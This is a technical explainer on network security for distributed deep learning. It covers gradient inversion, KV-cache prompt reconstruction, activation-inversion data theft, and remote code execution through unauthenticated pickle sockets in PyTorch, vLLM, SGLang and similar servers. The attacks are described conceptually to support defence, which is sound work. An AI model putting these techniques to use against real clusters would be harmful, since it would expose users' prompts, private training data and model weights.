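# Securing communication between nodes in distributed deep learning: encryption, authentication and what they cost

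## What the nodes send each other and what protects it

Distributed deep learning trains or runs one neural network on many processors at once. The processors may be in a single building, joined by links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second, or in the homes of strangers, connected only by the internet. Each does only part of the job, so they constantly exchange partial results, corrections to the model, the model itself, and instructions about what to do next. An attacker who can read those messages may learn what data went into the model, and one who can change or forge them may corrupt the model or take over the machines.

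The defences come from ordinary network security. Encryption hides a message from everyone but its recipient. Authentication establishes which machine is at the other end of a connection. Authorization is the separate decision about whether that machine may take part. Deep learning traffic is unusual because there is an enormous amount of it, much of it must arrive without delay, and for years most people assumed it revealed nothing worth stealing.

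A *node* is one machine in a distributed deep learning job, or one graphics processor (GPU) that acts as a separate participant. Nodes that connect directly to each other are *peers*.

### What crosses the network

A language model is a stack of layers, each with weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, a batch of text passes through the layers in order, and the intermediate results are called activations. Training then works backward through the layers from the model's error to compute a gradient for each weight, which measures how strongly and in which direction changing that weight would alter the error. An optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights before the next batch.

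Large models need many nodes because one node cannot hold them. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model at 200 GB, and the memory for training it at often four to ten times that. The paper also uses a much smaller model, about the size of GPT-2 (128 million parameters), to illustrate the main ways of dividing the work, which gives a sense of the messages the nodes exchange.

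Under *data parallelism*, every node holds the whole model and works on different text. The copies have to stay identical, so the nodes average their gradients before each update. They do this with an *all-reduce*, which is a collective operation (an exchange involving a whole group of nodes). Each node contributes a tensor, or array of numbers, and every node receives the sum or average. There is one gradient per weight, so the tensor is as large as the model.

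*Pipeline parallelism* splits the layers into consecutive stages. Each node sends its activations to the next node, and in the backward pass the next node sends back the gradients for those activations.

*Tensor parallelism* splits each layer across several nodes. Each node computes a slice of the same matrix multiplication, and the nodes must merge their partial results before the next one can start. This takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At the timings Avesani and colleagues assume, the forward pass needs one every 1.5 milliseconds. Engineers therefore run tensor parallelism over their fastest connections, usually inside one machine on NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs.

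*Expert parallelism* places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different nodes. The experts are sub-networks, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of the many available. The nodes exchange data in an *all-to-all*, in which every node sends a different piece of data to every other node. According to *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025), each expert layer needs one all-to-all before it and another after it.

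Real training runs combine these. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, tallied the traffic of one in-house Huawei model with two trillion parameters.

| Division of the work | What crosses | Exchange | GPT-2-sized example (Avesani and colleagues) | Share of traffic, two-trillion-parameter model (Liao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | All-reduce | 256 MB, once per update | 1.34% |
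| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients | Node to next node | 50 MB each way, per boundary and batch of 32 sequences | 0.14% |
| Tensor | Partial results inside a layer | All-reduce | 50 MB, four times per layer and batch | 52.9% |
| Expert | Tokens on their way to and from experts | All-to-all | No experts in this model | 1.54% |

The other 44% came from sequence parallelism, which divides long texts among nodes. This uneven distribution helps security, because the heaviest traffic stays among neighbouring processors and the data-parallel traffic, which has to travel furthest, is a very small share of the total.

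Inference, or running a trained model, produces different messages. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) calls processing the prompt *prefill* and generating the answer, one token at a time, *decoding*. The model stores a key vector and a value vector for each token at every attention layer, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt at each step. This *KV cache* grows with every token. When a model spans several nodes, they pass activations along as in pipeline training. The cache keeps these messages small because the nodes only have to send the newest token's vector, and *Model-Distributed Inference for Large Language Models at the Edge* (2025) uses this saving on small devices. But some services run prefill and decoding on separate groups of machines, so they have to send the cache itself across the network. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues,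 2025) describes the cache as often gigabytes in size and almost always unencrypted between nodes.

Nodes also send weights, for instance when a node joins late and needs the current model. Every system also uses control messages to specify who belongs to the group and at which address, what shape the next tensor has, when to start and stop, and in some systems which code to run. In NCCL, NVIDIA's widely used library for collective operations, separate processes join a group by presenting a shared unique identifier (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Demystifying NCCL*). Control messages are much smaller than gradients, but a forged one can do far more damage than a forged gradient.

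### Counting links

The number of possible pairs of nodes is a poor measure of a system's exposure to attack, although a common worry is that exposure grows with the square of the system's size when every node talks to every other. The number of pairs does grow roughly that fast, since *n* nodes form *n*(*n*−1)/2 possible pairs. That gives 28 pairs for 8 nodes, 523,776 for 1,024 nodes, and 54,285 for the 330 contributor nodes in the internet training run that *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports.

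Most collective operations use few of the possible links between nodes. A naive all-reduce uses them all, because every node sends its whole tensor to every other. With 8 nodes and a 256 MB gradient, it moves 56 copies, or 14.3 GB. Production libraries avoid it. In a *ring* all-reduce, each node sends only to its successor and receives only from its predecessor, so *n* nodes use *n* links. The nodes cut the tensor into *n* chunks and pass them round the ring, adding as they go, until each node holds one finished chunk. A second trip round the ring distributes the finished chunks to every node, bringing the total moved to 3.6 GB. A *tree* moves the same total over *n*−1 links in fewer steps. NCCL sets up rings and pairs of trees when a group forms and reuses them for every later operation.

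All-to-all is the exception, since it uses every pair within the group that shares the experts. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, spread its experts 64 ways, which makes 2,016 pairs.

Even then, outsiders attack the ports on which nodes wait for connections, rather than pairs of nodes. Each node needs only one or a few ports, however many peers connect to it, so the number of ports grows in proportion to *n*. An eavesdropper attacks a cable or a switch, and a single switch may carry the traffic of thousands of pairs.

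In many clusters, each node accepts commands from any machine that can reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that each node independently has a 0.1% chance of a break-in during a job. With 1,024 nodes, the chance that at least one is broken into is 64%. If intruders can't get beyond the nodes they break into, the expected number of compromised nodes is about one. If an intruder can command every other node from there, it is 0.64 × 1,024, or about 656. For 8 nodes, the two figures are 0.008 and 0.064. While break-ins are rare, the expected loss under universal trust grows roughly as *n*², both in a ring with *n* links and in a full mesh. Restricting what a node will do at another node's request therefore helps much more than reducing the number of connections.

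The simplest way for two nodes to recognise each other is to share a secret. With one secret per pair, 330 nodes need 54,285 secrets, and a 331st node adds 330 more. One secret for the whole cluster is easy to hand out, but any node that has it can pose as any other, and if it is stolen, every node must change it. *Certificates* avoid both problems. Each node generates a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. A certificate authority, whose own public key every node carries, signs a statement that this public key belongs to this node. A cluster of 330 nodes then needs 330 certificates, and adding a node takes one more. However, anyone who steals the authority's private key can certify nodes of their own.

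### Four threats

**Eavesdropping.** Someone with access to a switch, another customer on a badly separated network, or an internet provider along the route might read messages in transit. The eavesdropper gets the model if the messages hold weights, and may be able to recover the user's prompt if they hold a KV cache. Luo and colleagues reconstruct prompts by trial. An attacker who has the model's weights takes one position at a time, computes the cache entry that each candidate token would produce, and keeps the token whose entry matches the stolen one.

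Gradients can reveal the data a model was trained on. As AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* notes, nodes usually transmit information about the model, such as weights, and not the training dataset. But *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker who knows the model's weights and has one node's gradient can reconstruct training examples. The attacker starts with random noise in place of the training example, computes the gradient that the noise would produce, and adjusts the noise step by step to bring the two gradients together. As they converge, the noise turns into the original image or sentence.

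Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the attack under favorable conditions. The networks had random weights, and for images the researchers altered them to make them smooth enough for the method. The paper's meta-reviewer called the observation interesting but doubted that the attack would be plausible where gradients are batched, or averaged over many examples (NeurIPS, 2019).

That doubt no longer holds for some models. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recover 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, from a single gradient and without altering the training. If only one example *x* in the batch activates a given neuron in the first layer, the gradient for that neuron's weights is *c·x* and the gradient for its bias (a constant that the neuron adds) is *c*, so dividing the first by the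 second gives *x* exactly. The attack then subtracts that example's contribution from the total, which leaves other neurons with a single example each, and repeats the process. It requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives the whole input, and many image networks do not begin with one.

Text has also become easier to recover. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructed text from the averaged gradient of 16 film reviews in a six-billion-parameter model. It scored 76.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences, while the best earlier method scored 31.6. Some meaningful text was still recoverable when the gradient was averaged over 128 reviews.

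In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested the 2019 style of attack on modern vision models and judged reconstruction improbable in performance-optimized configurations, even for a single image. This result and the more worrying ones can all be correct, because the study didn't test text, attacks that solve for the input directly, or attacks that use a learned model of the data. A gradient from a large modern image classifier is probably hard to invert by matching, but one from a language model fine-tuning on a few private documents warrants the same protection as the documents.

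How much an eavesdropper collects also depends on the collective operation. In a ring, a tap on one link reveals one chunk of the sender's gradient on its own and the rest only as running sums with other nodes' gradients. An eavesdropper who taps the links both into and out of a node can subtract the incoming data from the outgoing data to recover that node's whole gradient, apart from rounding. Similarly, in a ring of more than two nodes, a neighbour acting alone gets only the one unsummed chunk, and recovering the whole gradient requires the neighbours on both sides to collude. This qualifies a warning by Zhu and colleagues that any participant in a ring can steal its neighbours' data.

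Encryption stops eavesdroppers from reading messages, though they can still see each message's size, timing and endpoints. The usual alternative is to add noise to the gradients, but in the 2019 tests, noise strong enough to stop the attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard image set, from 76.3% to 45.3%. Weaker noise may not be enough. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) still recovered text with more than 70% word overlap at noise levels where an earlier method recovered almost nothing.

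**Alteration.** Someone on the route may change messages without reading them. Training can tolerate some accidental errors in gradients, but an attacker can easily corrupt them. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.001 in the common 16-bit format FP16 changes it to about 65.5. All-reduce then adds the false value into the sum and delivers it to every node. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because in several common schemes flipping a bit in the encrypted message flips the same bit in the decrypted one. *Authenticated encryption* protects against this because it also lets the receiver detect any change.

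**Impersonation.** An attacker may pose as a node, or as the whole cluster to a node that wants to join. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker holds one end of the encrypted connection. Authentication exposes anyone who claims another node's name, but it doesn't stop a stranger who connects under a new name with a new key, or under many new names (a *Sybil attack*). Keeping strangers out requires authorization.

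**A malicious node that the system properly admitted** has a genuine certificate, is on the list of admitted nodes, and sends messages that decrypt correctly. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) demonstrates an attack by such a node. In a six-stage pipeline that was fine-tuning a language model, the third stage did its work correctly but kept a copy of the activations it received. The attacker had trained a second model to turn activations back into words, using public text run through the original, freely available model. This works because fine-tuning barely changes the activations of the early layers. On GPT2-XL, the attack recovered 62% of private email addresses exactly.

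Encryption between nodes can't help here, because the attacker is the intended recipient. Authorization can limit what the node may request from others and can expel it once someone detects the attack. A node that only reads data is hard to detect, but false gradients leave evidence because other nodes can compare or recompute them.

### The handshake

To encrypt their traffic, two nodes need a shared key that nobody else has. On an open network, they have to create it by exchanging messages that eavesdroppers can read. These opening messages of a connection are called the *handshake*.

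1. *Ephemeral key exchange.* Node A picks a random secret *a* and sends the value *gᵃ*, computed in a mathematical group where that step is easy and its reversal infeasible. Node B picks *b* and sends *gᵇ*. A raises B's value to the power *a*, B raises A's to the power *b*, and both arrive at *gᵃᵇ*. An eavesdropper has seen *gᵃ* and *gᵇ* and cannot get there from them. Both nodes discard *a* and *b* afterwards, so someone who records the traffic now and steals a node's long-term private key next year still cannot read it.

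2. *Proof of identity.* A now shares a secret with somebody, but it might be an attacker on the route who runs one exchange with A, another with B, and reads everything in between. So B sends its certificate, together with a signature, made with its long-term private key, over a digest of all the handshake messages so far. A checks the certificate against the authority's public key and the signature against the public key in the certificate. The attacker cannot sign as B over the values that A received. For *mutual authentication*, A then proves itself to B in the same way.

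3. *Session keys.* Both nodes feed the shared secret and the digest into a function that derives fresh keys, one for each direction. Each sends a check value computed from the new secrets, which confirms that both saw the same handshake.

On the web, usually only the server proves its identity when the connection is set up, and the user logs in later. Nodes have no separate login step and either one can harm the other, so both need to prove their identity. Some peer-to-peer systems do without a certificate authority and use a *key-based identity*, in which a node's name is its public key or is derived from it. The node's signature then proves that it owns its name, but not who runs it.

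The handshake establishes each node's identity to the other. An access list or a *credential* then determines whether B may join this job or send A commands. A credential is a signed statement that a given identity, holding a given key, has been admitted until a given time.

### Protecting each message: TLS 1.3 and QUIC

Once the nodes have session keys, they protect every message with authenticated encryption, most often AES-GCM. AES-GCM takes the key, the message and a number that the sender must never reuse with the same key, and produces the encrypted message and a 16-byte tag. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

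TLS 1.3, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2018, provides all of this for connections over TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery. It allows only authenticated encryption and splits data into records of at most 16,384 bytes. It uses the count of records to form the never-repeated number, so the receiver also detects if someone replays, drops or reorders records. A 256 MB gradient fills 15,625 records, each with about 22 bytes of header and tag, which adds 0.13% to the traffic.

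TLS provides mutual authentication only if the software requests it. TLS 1.3 also has a mode that lets a returning client send data in its first message. An attacker can record and replay this early data. That may be harmless when the data is a request to read a web page, but sending a command to a node this way is a bad idea.

QUIC, from 2021, uses the TLS 1.3 handshake but runs over UDP, a simpler protocol that sends individual packets with no guarantees, so QUIC handles reliable delivery itself. A new TLS connection over TCP normally takes two round trips before the first request can leave, one for TCP and one for TLS, which QUIC combines into one. QUIC also carries several independent streams, so one lost packet need not hold up the rest, and a connection can survive a change of network address. These features matter on home internet lines but hardly at all inside a datacentre. However,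 QUIC encrypts each packet of roughly 1,200 to 1,500 bytes separately, so the same gradient needs around 200,000 encryptions.

### What encryption costs

A message of *m* bytes takes roughly *a* + *m*/*B* seconds on a link, where *a* is the fixed delay and *B* the bandwidth. Encryption adds a fixed cost *e* to each message, for setting up the cipher and handling the tag. What it adds beyond that depends on how the software arranges the work. If the node encrypts the whole message before it sends any of it, the time grows by *m*/*C*, where *C* is the speed of encryption:

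*a* + *e* + *m*/*B* + *m*/*C*

If the node encrypts the next piece while the previous one is on the wire, the slower of the two processes sets the pace:

*a* + *e* + *m*/min(*B*, *C*)

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives a ceiling of 13.9 GB/s for AES-256-GCM on one processor core, which is a good value for *C*.

Sending the 256 MB gradient unprotected over a 400 Gbit/s (50 GB/s) datacentre link takes 5.1 ms. Encrypting it on one core takes 18.4 ms, so the total is 23.5 ms if encryption finishes before sending starts. If the core encrypts while the link sends, the total falls to 18.4 ms, still more than three times the unprotected time. One core encrypts 13.9 GB/s, so keeping the link full takes 50/13.9 = 3.6 cores, or four in practice, and the receiver needs as many to decrypt.

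On a 200 Mbit/s internet connection, or 25 MB/s, the same gradient takes 10.2 seconds to send. Encrypting it first still adds 18 milliseconds, which is under 0.2% more time, and encrypting at the link's full speed uses about 0.2% of one core. Bulk encryption over the internet therefore adds almost no time or processor load, so a project that leaves it out needs a reason other than performance.

Tensor parallelism requires the highest data rate. To finish a 50 MB ring all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds, each of eight GPUs has to send about 59 GB/s. Encrypting this traffic on ordinary processor cores would take about 34 cores per machine for sending alone.

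Encryption slows small messages mainly through its fixed setup time. One token's activation vector in the GPT-2-sized model is 1,536 bytes, and Hu and colleagues put the delay per hop at about one microsecond in NCCL's fastest mode. Asad and Grunseid found a fixed setup time of 3 to 6 microseconds for small encrypted transfers between a processor and its GPU. Adding that to each hop would make the message take four to seven times as long. The setup time also recurs at every step that has to wait for the previous one. A ring of 1,024 nodes takes 2,046 such steps per all-reduce, which adds 6 to 12 milliseconds, whereas a balanced tree takes about 20 steps and adds around a tenth of a millisecond. On an internet link with a delay of 50 milliseconds, both the setup time of a message and the processor time of a handshake would be negligible.

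The formulas leave out the effect of giving up RDMA (remote direct memory access), which matters in datacentres. Fast clusters use RDMA so that a network card can read or write another machine's memory without involving its operating system. TLS usually runs as software on the processor, so a cluster that adopts it loses this direct path. NCCL's ordinary socket mode, for example, first copies data from the GPU into the machine's main memory, and the receiving side copies it back. Switching from RDMA to TLS over TCP therefore increases *a* and reduces *B* even before encryption, and a fair measurement has to include that loss.

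## PyTorch Distributed and vLLM: nodes that trust their network

PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks, handles communication between nodes through its `torch.distributed` package. The package's developers deliberately left out authentication and encryption because they assumed the nodes would share a private network. Other software has inherited that assumption, including vLLM, a popular inference server (a program that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests).

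### How a PyTorch job forms

The user starts a copy of the same script for each process in the job, typically with one process per GPU. These processes then have to find each other, a step that PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017) calls *rendezvous*. By default, each process reads four settings: the address and port of one machine, the number of processes in the job, and its own number, or *rank*, counting from 0.

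The address belongs to the process with rank 0, which hosts a *TCPStore*, a directory where processes save and look up entries by name. Each process stores the details the others need to connect to it, then waits until all have joined. They then set up a *backend*, the library that carries out the collective operations. PyTorch recommends NCCL for NVIDIA GPUs and Gloo for CPUs. Gloo normally connects every process to every other, but a setting makes it open connections only as needed, which shortens startup.

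None of the four settings is secret. A process supplies its own rank, and nothing verifies it. Anyone who can reach the store can therefore try to take a real node's place or, in principle, change an entry so that a node connects to the wrong machine.

### A policy of no protection

The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 states that the distributed features are intended for internal communication only and that, for performance reasons, they have neither authorization nor encryption. A node accepts connections from any address and runs whatever work it receives without checking it. Anyone with access to the network can therefore run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. According to the policy, the developers don't consider any of this a vulnerability.

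The one partial exception is an optional TLS transport for Gloo in PyTorch's *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp*, a source file from the same version. Whoever builds PyTorch has to include it, and the user has to select it and supply each node's private key and certificate, as well as the certificate authority's certificate. Otherwise Gloo on Linux uses plain TCP. The option covers only Gloo's own connections, so the TCPStore and NCCL, which carries the GPU traffic, remain unprotected. PyTorch gives no figure for its overhead.

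The policy also gives no measurement to support the performance argument, which is much stronger for gradients than for the store. Encrypting gradients in software at datacentre speeds ties up several processor cores, which is a good reason not to do it. The store, however, carries small messages, mostly while the job starts. If a mutual handshake took rank 0 one millisecond of processor time, 96,000 processes would require 96 seconds of work, or three seconds across 32 cores. Red Hat's *PyTorch Distributed is changing and torchcomms is why* (2026) reports that setting up the default process group on 96,000 GPUs takes 265 seconds with NCCL and 24 seconds with a newer backend. Three more seconds would be noticeable in the faster case, but only at startup, so performance is a poor reason to leave the store unauthenticated.

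The newer backend belongs to TorchComms, a redesign of PyTorch's communication layer that was under way in July 2026. The goals Red Hat describes are faster startup, larger jobs and new kinds of exchange, and they don't include authentication or encryption.

### Is it a flaw?

Security researchers have repeatedly tried to get PyTorch's behavior listed as a vulnerability in the CVE catalogue, a public list of software flaws. One entry, CVE-2024-5480 from June 2024, concerned PyTorch's remote procedure call (RPC) framework, which lets one node run a function on another. The framework didn't restrict which functions a node could request, so a worker could have the master node run Python's `eval`, which executes any text as code. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5480* shows that the entry initially had a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

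The entry's original wording, preserved in *CVE-2024-5480* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, limited the problem to versions before 2.2.2, which implied that 2.2.2 had fixed it. Bonaccorso (2024) looked for the fix on behalf of Debian, a Linux distribution that packages PyTorch, but couldn't find one, and in *Bug#1072969* warned Debian's package maintainers not to trust CVE descriptions. On 1 October 2024 Bonaccorso closed the bug report as a non-issue that PyTorch disputed. The next day, the body that had issued the CVE number rejected the CVE.

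CVE-2024-48063 followed at the end of that month, over unsafe loading of data in PyTorch's RemoteModule. It has not been rejected, but it carries a note that multiple parties dispute it because the behavior is intended. Sources also disagree about which versions it affects. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists 2.5.0 as the fixed version. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* marks 2.6.0 as vulnerable too, but calls the report a non-issue that the CVE catalogue should probably reject. Another RPC report was rejected soon after it was scored. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* shows it with a score of 9.8 on 20 March 2025 and as rejected by 1 April. According to the withdrawal notice reproduced in Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory*, the advisory describes "known functionality of PyTorch".

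The maintainers argue that a distributed training framework is meant to run code on other machines. An attacker has to be on the network first, and the documentation tells users to keep attackers off it. The security company Protect AI disagreed. Its *Remote Code Execution in Distributed RPC Framework* (2024) treats the missing check as the defect and recommends a list of known, safe functions that nodes may call. That would stop a stranger from calling `eval`, but users write their own functions, so each job would have to register the ones it permits. A stranger could still call those, because the framework would not verify who was calling.

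Both sides agree on what the software does but disagree about who should make it safe. The maintainers are right that no small patch would fix the problem. Still, rejecting the entries has a practical drawback, because many organizations learn about risks from scanners that look for known vulnerabilities. In a PyTorch forum thread, *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a user reported that upgrading from 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 had not cleared a warning about the RPC flaw. Other participants explained that the distributed features were only for trusted environments. The user passed this on, and the team that runs the scanner removed the risk flag from PyTorch. That was reasonable if the user's network was closed, but a scan of package versions can't establish that.

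### vLLM inherits the design

vLLM can spread a model over several machines, using the tensor, pipeline and data parallelism described earlier. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, calls all communication between nodes "insecure by default" and says that operators must protect it by placing the nodes on an isolated network. This includes PyTorch's own traffic and transfers of the KV cache.

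The problem can also arise on a single machine, because vLLM can use `torch.distributed` there too. When it does so over TCP, PyTorch creates a TCPStore that by default accepts connections on every network interface. A server often has several interfaces, such as one on the cluster's private network and another that faces the office or the internet. The vLLM project describes PyTorch's default as known and intentional.

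Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) traces vLLM's security philosophy to PyTorch. This philosophy puts performance first and makes system administrators responsible for providing a secure environment. Three vulnerabilities from 2025 show how much this approach required of administrators.

CVE-2025-30202 concerns a broadcast socket in vLLM, which used the messaging library ZeroMQ for some of the traffic between machines. The primary machine opened the socket on all its network interfaces, on a random port, and broadcast updates to the secondary machines. Anyone else who connected received them too. According to the project's advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), this information was of no use to an attacker because ZeroMQ carried only descriptions of the tensors, while the tensors themselves travelled through `torch.distributed`. However, according to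 the same advisory, a client could slow or block the broadcasts by connecting many times and never reading the data.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* instead warned that the socket exposed private queries. Red Hat and NVD both scored the flaw 7.5, but Red Hat rated the harm to confidentiality as high and the harm to availability as none, while NVD did the reverse. NVD's rating has better support because vLLM's advisory traces the data through the code function by function, and Red Hat offers no such trace. vLLM 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

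CVE-2025-47277 is a vulnerability in PyNcclPipe, one of vLLM's experimental ways to move the KV cache between machines. An operator could give PyNcclPipe a private address with the `--kv-ip` setting and reasonably expect it to accept connections only there. But the underlying TCPStore used that address only for outgoing connections and accepted incoming ones on every interface. Someone who could reach the server from another network could therefore send a message that ran code on it.

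Three parties reported this independently. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), PyTorch also received a private report and decided that the store's behavior was intentional, so vLLM 0.8.5 added a workaround that ties the store to the chosen address. The flaw scores 9.8 in that record, but Red Hat rated it only moderate because it affected only the few deployments that used PyNcclPipe with vLLM's older V0 engine, sat on more than one network, and relied on `--kv-ip` for protection. Operators of those deployments had followed the documentation, though, which makes this case harder to dismiss than the disputed PyTorch entries.

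**Unsafe deserialization across machines (CVE-2025-30165).** To send a Python object over a network, a program turns it into bytes (serialization), and the receiver turns the bytes back into an object (deserialization). Python's built-in format for this is *pickle*. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle as a stack of instructions that the receiver carries out in order. These can include instructions to run a program, so whoever writes a pickle can control the machine that loads it.

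The secondary machines in vLLM's V0 engine loaded pickles from the primary machine's broadcasts. An attacker who had broken into the primary machine could therefore take over all the others, and so could someone on the local network who redirected a secondary machine's connection. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), the project chose not to fix this because a fix would be invasive, V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and few deployments used tensor parallelism across several machines. The project advised anyone running such a deployment to use a secure network. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version, and the newer V1 engine never had the flaw.

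vLLM's maintainers have also used PyTorch's argument. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-568* (2026), they contest another pickle report, with a score of 9.8, on the ground that vLLM doesn't use the function in the way the report describes. The danger arises only if someone else exposes that internal function to a network.

### ShadowMQ: the same mistake in six projects

In November 2025, the company Oligo Security reported that CVE-2025-30165 was one instance of a wider pattern, which it named ShadowMQ. Oligo had first found the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. The Python library for ZeroMQ has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. Llama Stack used this function on sockets that accepted connections without authentication. Oligo then looked at other inference software and repeatedly found the same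 combination.

| Product | Developer | CVE | Response, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | vLLM project | CVE-2025-30165 | Moved users to the V1 engine; V0 not repaired |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | CVE-2025-23254 | Added an authentication code (HMAC) to messages, May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
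| SGLang | SGLang project | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft | None | Unpatched |

Oligo attributes the spread of this pattern to copying. The evidence is good for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and for Max Server, which borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo describes the same pattern in Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM but doesn't identify a file that either project copied. Their programmers could easily have written the same code independently, because the ZeroMQ library provides the unsafe function.

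Oligo also searched the internet for the distinctive bytes with which a ZeroMQ socket opens a connection. It found thousands of exposed sockets, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. This count is only an upper limit on the number of vulnerable machines, since much other software uses ZeroMQ and a socket is vulnerable only if the program behind it unpickles the data it receives. Oligo, which sells a product that detects such attacks, demonstrated the flaw on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It didn't report that criminals had exploited ShadowMQ, whereas attackers have exploited Ray, another framework with an open cluster interface, on a large scale.

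In March 2026, CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, described two more places where SGLang unpickled ZeroMQ messages from unauthenticated senders. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In July, the centre found the same flaw in a subsystem for expert parallelism. No patch existed when the centre published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). SGLang's maintainers had begun to move to msgpack, but pickle was still the default for messages between processes.

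### What each protection would have changed

Encrypting these sockets would not have stopped the attacks on servers that accept connections from anyone. An attacker would have completed the handshake like any other client and sent the malicious pickle over the encrypted connection, and the server would have decrypted and loaded it.

NVIDIA's *TCP TLS* describes optional TLS for Dynamo, which coordinates vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM servers. It encrypts connections between Dynamo's frontends, which receive users' requests, and the workers that run the model. The machine that accepts a connection presents a certificate, but no setting requires one from the machine that opens it. This protects prompts and answers from eavesdroppers but doesn't stop a stranger from connecting to a worker. TLS is also off by default, and NVIDIA gives no overhead figures. A later version, described in NVIDIA's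 *TLS configuration*, supports mutual authentication for outside clients of the frontend, but messages about the state of the KV cache are still unencrypted when sent over ZeroMQ.

Authentication keeps strangers out if the receiver checks it before deserializing anything. NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM uses an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and discards the message if the two differ, so it never unpickles a message from an attacker who lacks the key. However, an HMAC doesn't hide the message, and when a whole cluster shares the key, an attacker who steals it from one node can impersonate any other. Mutual TLS with a separate certificate for each node would fix both problems.

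In CVE-2025-30165, the secondary machines opened the connection, so they needed to verify the primary machine's identity. A certificate check would have stopped an attacker who redirected the connection, but not one who controlled the primary machine, because that machine would have held a genuine certificate.

A safe data format such as JSON or msgpack helps even then, because it describes values such as numbers, text and lists, and contains no instructions for the receiver to execute. A compromised node can still send false values, but it can't run arbitrary code on other nodes just by having them load a message. Developers do have to define what each message contains, which they could skip with pickle.

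Restricting pickle is a weaker remedy than replacing it. SGLang tried blocking known dangerous operations, but CERT/CC reported in late July 2026 that the blocklist was incomplete and an attacker could get around it. PyTorch has a more restrictive loader for saved models, which its policy described as secure to the developers' knowledge. But according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, before version 2.10.0 a malicious file could corrupt memory in that loader and potentially execute code. PyTorch's policy rates safetensors, a format for model weights, as the safest option, though the most limited in what it can store.

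Replacing pickle doesn't control who may send commands, either. One of the flaws that CERT/CC reported in July let a remote attacker copy all of a model's weights out of SGLang if the operator had set no API keys. The attacker called one function to set up an NCCL broadcast and another to start the transfer. Both functions were ordinary features and the attack required no unsafe deserialization, so only authorization would have stopped it.

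### How far network isolation goes

PyTorch and vLLM leave encryption and authentication to the network. An isolated network keeps outsiders from reaching the nodes' ports, which prevents every attack in this section that starts from outside. Isolation works with unmodified software, protects NCCL and RDMA traffic as well as the TCPStore, and adds no encryption time. Some operators also encrypt network traffic beneath the framework. For a cluster with one owner, one job and well-maintained machines, isolation is a sensible first defence.

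Trusting the network depends on the operator knowing everywhere the software accepts connections, and software defaults have made this difficult. vLLM's broadcast socket used a random port, so operators couldn't write a firewall rule for it in advance. SGLang's scheduler by default accepts connections only from its own machine, but Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* points out that every serving example in the official installation guide changes this setting to all interfaces. Red Hat runs vLLM in containers that have only one network interface, so operators can't separate trusted from untrusted traffic by choosing an interface and need explicit rules about which containers may connect.

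vLLM's guide advises operators to block every incoming connection except those to the port for users' requests, but the machine behind that port is on the isolated network. vLLM's API key protects only URL paths that begin with `/v1`. A caller without the key can run the model through `/invocations` or halt it through `/pause`. The caller can also invoke arbitrary internal methods if the server is in a development mode that operators should never enable in production. The guide therefore recommends a separate proxy in front of vLLM that lets through only requests to the paths users need.

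Isolation no longer helps once an attacker controls a machine inside the network, because the other nodes accept that machine's connections like any others. The attacker can gain control without breaking in through the network, for example with a malicious software package, a stolen password or a job on the same cluster. From there, the attacker may be able to reach the remaining machines through PyTorch's open RPC interface or the pickles in vLLM's V0 engine.

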